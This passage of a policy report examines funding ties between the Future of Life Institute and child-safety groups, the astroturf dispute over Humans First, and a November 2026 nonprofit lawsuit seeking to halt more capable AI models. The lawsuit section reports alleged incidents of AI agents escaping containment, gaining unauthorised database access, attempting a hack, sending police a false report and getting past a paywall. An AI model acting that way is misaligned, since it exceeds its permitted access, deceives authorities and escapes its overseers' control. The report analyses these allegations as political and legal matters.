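The recommendations of November 2025 are a better test of the effect of FLI's money, because the Young People's Alliance was by then a grantee. Its director, Sam Hiner, told Axios that AI companions were a "crutch" that weakened children's ability to connect with other people. The grant was for building a coalition, so it may have supported this work. But the recommendations asked for an adults-only rule and age checks, and Axios' account of them does not mention catastrophic risk, FLI's main concern, so any attempt by FLI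 to include it seems to have failed.

The declaration of March 2026 covers both concerns, and one of its 33 principles combines them in a single sentence. It calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. In a survey of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Those figures are surprisingly close, given how badly messages about extinction did in earlier research. But the earlier studies had people rank messages or measured their willingness to act, whereas respondents to this survey could approve of any number of principles without giving anything up.

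The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had a large part in producing the text. Its conference website, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), credits the preamble to FLI and dates the New Orleans meeting to January 26–28. AIChief's *AI's Political Resistance Rises* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge, describes a gathering of about 90 political and community leaders who did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. Those who spoke to The Verge said Tegmark had invited them. FLI deliberately left out AI companies. Even the least popular principle had the support of 94% of attendees, which is less impressive because the organiser had picked them.

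Participants gave their own reasons for joining. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped to draft the declaration after months of conversations with Tegmark. She found it similar to the union's rules for AI in schools and said the two organisations had been on "parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". She also thought the union could not put much pressure on legislators by itself. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told FLI that Silicon Valley and the federal government were pursuing a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. This objection to advanced AI is more typical of a religious conservative than of a safety researcher, and he was criticising an administration that most of his allies support.

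The parents who signed came mainly from small organisations, including Garcia's Blessed Mother Family Foundation, Parents RISE! and David's Legacy Foundation, whose founder, Maurine Molak, also co-founded ParentsSOS. Common Sense Media, Fairplay, ParentsTogether Action and Mothers Against Media Addiction are not on the list of organisations. Of the ten groups that Axios named in November, only Public Citizen and the Young People's Alliance appear on it. The large child-protection groups may not have objected to the declaration, or may never have been invited to sign, but their absence makes the coalition narrower on children's issues than the length of the list suggests. Many of the other organisations listed are small businesses.

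### New organisations

The Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition of conservative and child-protection groups, launched on March 30, 2026, with Janet Kelly as chief executive. According to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*, its members include NCOSE, the American Principles Project, the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies. It planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on lobbying and advertising, but neither Axios nor Fox News named its donors. Fox News' *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026) describes a launch video built around parents' testimony to Congress.

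The alliance calls itself "pro-innovation" and "pro-family", and its aims mostly concern children, workers and creators. Its video includes the question "Are we going to control AI, or is AI going to control us?" An AI safety group could have written that line, but most viewers probably take it to be as much about the power of technology companies as about AI escaping human control. Two members, NCOSE and the American Principles Project, later met White House officials to discuss trading preemption for federal child-safety law.

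The Pro-Human AI Coalition is closer to FLI. Its co-founders are Tomicah Tillemann (its chief executive), Lara Galinsky (its executive director), Frank McCourt (the founder of Project Liberty), Anthony Aguirre (of FLI) and Max Henderson (of the consultancy Ergo Impact). FLI and Omidyar's philanthropic network sit on its steering committee and also make their own grants. The coalition has more than 50 member organisations and plans to work on policy, technical design, smaller countries' AI strategies, markets and political messaging. None of these areas is specifically about children. Tillemann's previous organisation, the Project Liberty Institute, had signed the March declaration but noted that the provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

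Of the shared organisations, the AI Psychological Research Coalition does the most for children and the least about catastrophic risk. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that the psychologist Zak Stein founded it with Fairplay, the Center for Humane Technology, the Human Change Foundation and a research centre at the University of North Carolina led by Mitch Prinstein. Prinstein had testified beside Garcia in the Senate. FLI was a partner in the coalition's first conference, held in Chapel Hill on October 19 and 20, 2026. Garcia and representatives of youth groups spoke there.

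The researchers and campaigners at the conference agreed on seven areas that urgently need study, including mental illness, dependence, relationships and child development. This work could fill the largest gap in the evidence, the lack of long-term studies of young users. None of the seven areas concerns loss of control. Combining research with campaigning, as the coalition does in a literature review it calls "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy", also carries a risk, because campaigners have an interest in what the research finds. Dalia Hashad of FLI told the conference, "We are in a public health emergency", a stronger claim than the evidence supported.

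### The astroturf charge against Humans First

Humans First, which holds public meetings and protests about AI, is the most disputed of the new organisations. Critics call it astroturf, a campaign that wealthy interests set up to look like a popular movement. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* reports that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal of the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group in California without advertising where they worked. On this account, effective altruists needed a group that conservatives would trust, so they recruited Joe Allen, a former correspondent on Steve Bannon's podcast, and presented AI regulation in populist language. The Dossier later accused AI safety groups of using children to promote Utah's bill.

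David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, and Elon Musk repeated the charge. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported in March 2026 that Sacks had shared an essay on the subject by The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, and called the group "a censorship power play". Musk called the essay "troubling". He runs an AI company that new rules would affect, though Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) points out that he also signed FLI's pause letter in 2023.

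Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers of Humans First, told NBC News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and provided a loan, which the group would repay from individual donations. An organiser also told a Spitfire News reporter about the incubation when asked. The March declaration lists Ornstein under the Center for AI Safety, not Humans First, which suggests that the two had not fully separated by then.

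The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traces the early funding to Moskovitz's foundation. Amy Kremer, a founder of Women for Trump who now leads Humans First, replied that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years and that Humans First was independent by the time she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said. Her reply addresses direct donations, but the center could have made its loan from money it had received earlier.

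Critics have less support for the claim that the group's conservatives are puppets. Allen had spent five years on Bannon's podcast discussing the dangers of merging people with machines before he helped to start Humans First, and he told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged". Kremer said that stories of children manipulated by chatbots had drawn her in. Even The Dossier allows that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may hold their views sincerely, and says that the organisers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." By that account, professional organisers found people who already agreed with them, but "grassroots" was still a misleading word for a group that began with an established nonprofit's staff and money.

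Humans First has campaigned on both children and powerful AI. In March 2026 Kremer led a group to the office of Florida's House speaker to demand a vote on a bill that would have required a parent's permission for a child to open a companion chatbot account. In May more than 60 Trump supporters signed the group's letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. Spitfire News pointed out that the Florida bill would probably have required checks on every user's age, although nearly everyone at a meeting in New York raised a hand when asked if they worried about mass surveillance.

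The group began as a nonpartisan movement, with organisers who had worked for Kamala Harris and for Trump, but a month after the New York meeting it relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives". Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the cross-party version was "a great idea" in theory, but that the left and the right worked too differently. But Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that conservative outlets had disavowed the group and that, according to a source familiar with the administration, nobody in it had any influence at the White House. After liberals with anti-Trump signs turned up at its protests against data centres, its spokesman, Chris Barron, said that converting people into Republican voters had always been part of Trump's movement.

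### Did the money create the agreement?

The evidence mostly suggests that FLI paid people who already agreed with part of its programme. Child-protection groups had asked for audits without FLI's help, and the Young People's Alliance had worked with Encode before FLI gave it a grant. The Institute for Family Studies kept its own priorities, and its December 2025 letter to Trump argued only on behalf of children and families.

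The agreement is less independent than it looks. At least five organisations on the March declaration's list had won grants from FLI: the Institute for Family Studies, Organized Intelligence, PauseAI, the Young People's Alliance and the Economic Security Project. FLI also chose the guests, wrote the preamble, publicised the result as proof of a broad movement and then helped to found a coalition with a similar name. A legislator should not count each of these as a separate sign of public demand. The teachers' and actors' unions are stronger evidence because they have large memberships of their own and had practical reasons to worry about AI.

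No dispute between FLI and a family or youth group it funds has become public, though one would be good evidence of the group's independence. FLI's grantees do differ from one another. PauseAI wants to stop companies from developing more powerful models, while the Institute for Family Studies belongs to an alliance that promises "great AI with American values". Both could sign the declaration because it would prohibit superintelligence but leaves open what should happen to the models companies are building now.

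Grants can also change what a group works on without changing its beliefs. A parents' organisation with money for "AI safety actions" can send staff to hearings on chatbots when it might otherwise have sent them to hearings on social media. For parents whose children use companion chatbots, that may be a good use of the money, but the grant also gives the donor some influence over which dangers to children get attention.

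## The November 2026 lawsuit to halt new AI models

Signing the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026 required little of Heat Initiative, a campaign against the sexual exploitation of children online. On November 12 it went further by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court, alongside the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. The plaintiffs asked a judge to stop the companies from building more capable models. Their suit is mainly about AI escaping human control, whereas the families' lawsuits concerned what chatbots had done to particular people.

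### What the groups allege

The plaintiffs open Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* with the July break-in at Hugging Face, which the states suing OpenAI had also cited. They allege that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped the environments meant to contain them, and that the company took days to find out. They then list four smaller incidents:

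- An OpenAI agent tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.
- Another gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.
- An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report about an unsolved murder.
- Anthropic's Claude got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

None of these incidents came close to a mass disaster, so the groups use the companies' own warnings to connect them to one. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at roughly 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper, which found it plausible that AI could match human intelligence by 2030 and discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The groups argue that each more capable model would add to a danger nobody can manage, because the companies expect their models to start improving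 themselves soon, do not fully understand how those models work and have no reliable way to control them.

Some of this evidence is old. Sam Altman said in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. These remarks show what the two founders feared about AI in general, but they don't show what their companies know about the models they sell today.

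Anthropic's registration statement for its sale of shares, amended two days before the suit, is more useful to the plaintiffs. In it, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Companies write such warnings broadly, partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so this one does not show that a catastrophe is likely. But it supports the groups' choice of remedy, because the threat of damages is a weak deterrent if nobody could pay them.

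All the incidents named at the start of the complaint involve OpenAI or Anthropic. The plaintiffs open their case against Google, Meta and SpaceX mainly with statements by the companies' leaders and researchers. A judge could find the allegations sufficient against some defendants but not others.

Children do not appear in the lawsuit's opening argument or in the headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), which emphasises bioweapons and cyberattacks. The closest link to child protection is the plaintiffs' general argument, reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), that no other industry may treat its unsafe products as inevitable or regulate itself. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media had made much the same point using the example of car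 seats.

### The order they want

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two requests. The first would bar the companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than the most capable one they had on the filing date. The second would bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

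The first request would be hard to enforce because there is no agreed measure of capability. Suppose OpenAI trained a model that was no better at programming or biology but much better at noticing that a teenager was in crisis. The company would call this a safety improvement, but the plaintiffs could argue that the model was more capable, and a judge might have to settle such disputes model by model. The order would also bind only these five developers, so their competitors in China and elsewhere could continue.

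A halt would do little for children in the short term. The companies could keep offering teenagers every chatbot already on the market, and Character.AI, the app that Heat Initiative helped test, is not a defendant. A halt would help children later if it kept more persuasive models away from them.

Florida's attorney general had already combined the two causes more directly. In September, he asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The eight states that sued in October want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values, Claims Journal reports. Both requests would let development continue on certain conditions. The nonprofits' request, as EconoTimes describes it, makes no exception for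 a model that passes a safety test. It also includes nothing specifically for children, although a children's group is among the plaintiffs.

### Irreplaceable, the Alliance and their lawyers

Irreplaceable, the new advocacy group behind the Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants Americans to have "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". The slowdown means preventing AI systems that pose existential risks. The group tells website visitors that AI is making their children less safe, but none of its three demands is specifically about children.

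Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* explains how the group hopes to get a federal law. In 2026 it wants to turn anger over data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and "what AI is doing to our kids" into political power. In 2027 it would bring parents and child-safety organisations into a coalition with workers, teachers, faith leaders and others. It would press a new president and Congress to act in 2029. It wants binding rules in place by January 1, 2030, including a legal barrier to AI that endangers humanity.

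This plan uses anger about children to win support for a wider programme, which is close to issue-borrowing. But Irreplaceable has published the plan, so a parents' group can read it before deciding whether to join. The timetable may also explain why Irreplaceable went to court, since a law in 2030 could come too late if the companies are as close to self-improving AI as the plaintiffs believe.

Irreplaceable collects donations through ActBlue, a fundraising platform that Democrats and progressive groups use. The group's home page and plan name no large donors, so a prospective partner would have to ask who else pays for the work.

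The Alliance for Secure AI, whose legal name is Future Tech Insights Inc., has closer ties to conservatives. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, is a Republican strategist, while its sister organisation has donors with ties to effective altruism. Steinhauser told reporters that AI executives admit they "cannot reliably control" their technology but keep developing it.

Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971, is the oldest of the four. Before the suit, it had publicly supported both causes by signing the November 2025 recommendations on children's chatbots and the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

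The lawyers come from two private firms, one led by Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and from a legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). LASST also led a coalition of 29 members, including child-safety advocates, that filed a brief defending a California law on openness about AI training data against a challenge by Musk's company xAI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also lists LASST as a signatory. Heat Initiative was therefore working with lawyers who already had ties to other child-safety advocates.

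### How Heat Initiative came to join

Heat Initiative says it exists because the most powerful technology companies failed to protect children from sexual exploitation online. Its early campaigning largely focused on getting Apple to detect abuse images stored on iCloud. It still publishes an estimate of what Apple has earned from customers who store such images.

The group's work on AI began with products that children use. It tested Character.AI with ParentsTogether Action in 2025, and its website now lists "AI-enabled harms" alongside sexual abuse among its main concerns. Eight months before it joined the lawsuit, it also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for a conditional ban on superintelligence.

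Heat Initiative's website suggests why these steps made sense to the group. It writes that AI is "speeding up the failures we've watched for years", meaning that companies release products first and test them later. The group counts AI safety organisations as part of its movement, along with survivors, parents, litigators, youth groups and researchers, and describes them all as "acting on shared demands". The Center for Humane Technology had reached a similar view from its work on social media.

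But the lawsuit demands more than testing before release. Heat Initiative's headline position is that technology should be "proven safe for children before it reaches them", which would allow a company to release a model once it had that proof. Florida's request for outside guardrails is closer to that position than a halt is. Heat Initiative's home page does not mention catastrophic risk, so a donor who knew the group only from that page would probably not expect it to sue over the loss of human control.

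Given this gap, one could suspect that Heat Initiative lent its respected name to a case that others wanted to bring. But joining a lawsuit has drawbacks that signing a letter does not. The defendants can demand evidence from Heat Initiative and question its account of its losses, and some of its supporters may ask why money meant for fighting child abuse is going towards a case about cyberattacks. If the groups win, the order would put the AI safety groups' priority first. Heat Initiative probably risked little goodwill with the companies, since it was already campaigning against several of them.

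No other child-protection group is a plaintiff, although Common Sense Media, Fairplay, ParentsTogether Action and Mothers Against Media Addiction had all worked with Encode on legislation. Their absence is only weak evidence of disagreement. Each plaintiff has to show a loss of its own, so lawyers have reason to choose a few organisations whose losses they can prove.

### The money the plaintiffs say they lost

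California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice can be unlawful because it violates another law. In this case the groups accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, a harm to the community. Neighbours and cities have traditionally brought public nuisance claims against polluters. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property, including computer systems. Private plaintiffs cannot collect damages under the Unfair Competition Law, but a judge can order a business to stop the prohibited practice.

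Since voters changed the law in 2004, a private plaintiff can sue under it only after losing money or property because of the practice it challenges. The four groups claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work because of the companies' advancing models. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the California Medical Association, which had spent staff time responding to a policy of the insurer Aetna. The court allowed such costs to count if the organisation had a genuine existing mission, the practice threatened that mission, and the spending was separate from the lawsuit. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot qualify to sue in federal court just by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. The stricter federal rule gave the groups a good reason to choose a state court.

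Heat Initiative can easily show that studying runaway agents diverts its employees from work on child abuse. It will have more difficulty showing that more capable models threaten its mission. It could point to AI-made abuse images or manipulative companion chatbots, but existing models already cause those harms, and the suit is mainly about future models.

Irreplaceable's careers page lists preventing dangerous superintelligence among its purposes, so the threat to its mission is clear. But the companies can question whether fighting AI risk diverted resources from a group founded partly to do that. They can also question how long the new organisation's mission had existed before it sued. Public Citizen may be the safest plaintiff, since it has worked on many kinds of consumer harm for decades and can show what else its staff would have been doing.

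### The companies' replies and likely defences

A Meta spokesperson declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. OpenAI's reply to Florida's September request suggests what it might argue. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Claims Journal). OpenAI could argue that its pause makes an order unnecessary. The plaintiffs could answer that the pause shows a halt is practical, and that OpenAI can end a voluntary pause at any time. By suing five developers, the nonprofits have partly addressed OpenAI's objection to being singled out.

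Both movements had supported SB 53, but the companies could also use it against them. The law does not limit what developers build, so the companies could argue that legislators considered the danger and chose to require disclosure instead. This would not necessarily defeat the suit, because a law does not authorise a practice just by not prohibiting it. But California judges can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to make complicated economic policy, and halting new models at five of the world's largest AI developers would come close to that.

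A judge could more easily justify a narrower order than a complete halt. The alleged break-ins are past events, and a court could respond to them by requiring better containment or outside oversight without stopping development. To get a complete halt, the plaintiffs would have to show that the future danger is serious enough and that nothing less would prevent it. Executives' estimates of the odds may persuade the public more easily than a court. The companies may also claim that the First Amendment protects developing and releasing a model, and Judge Conway's early order on chatbot output in Garcia's case does not bind a California court.

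*Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) described the filing on November 17 but reported no ruling. Under California's rules, a defendant normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so the companies' first formal answers were not due before mid-December. Florida's request was still pending when the nonprofits sued, and it may give a judge the first chance to decide whether a court can restrict the development of new models on safety grounds.
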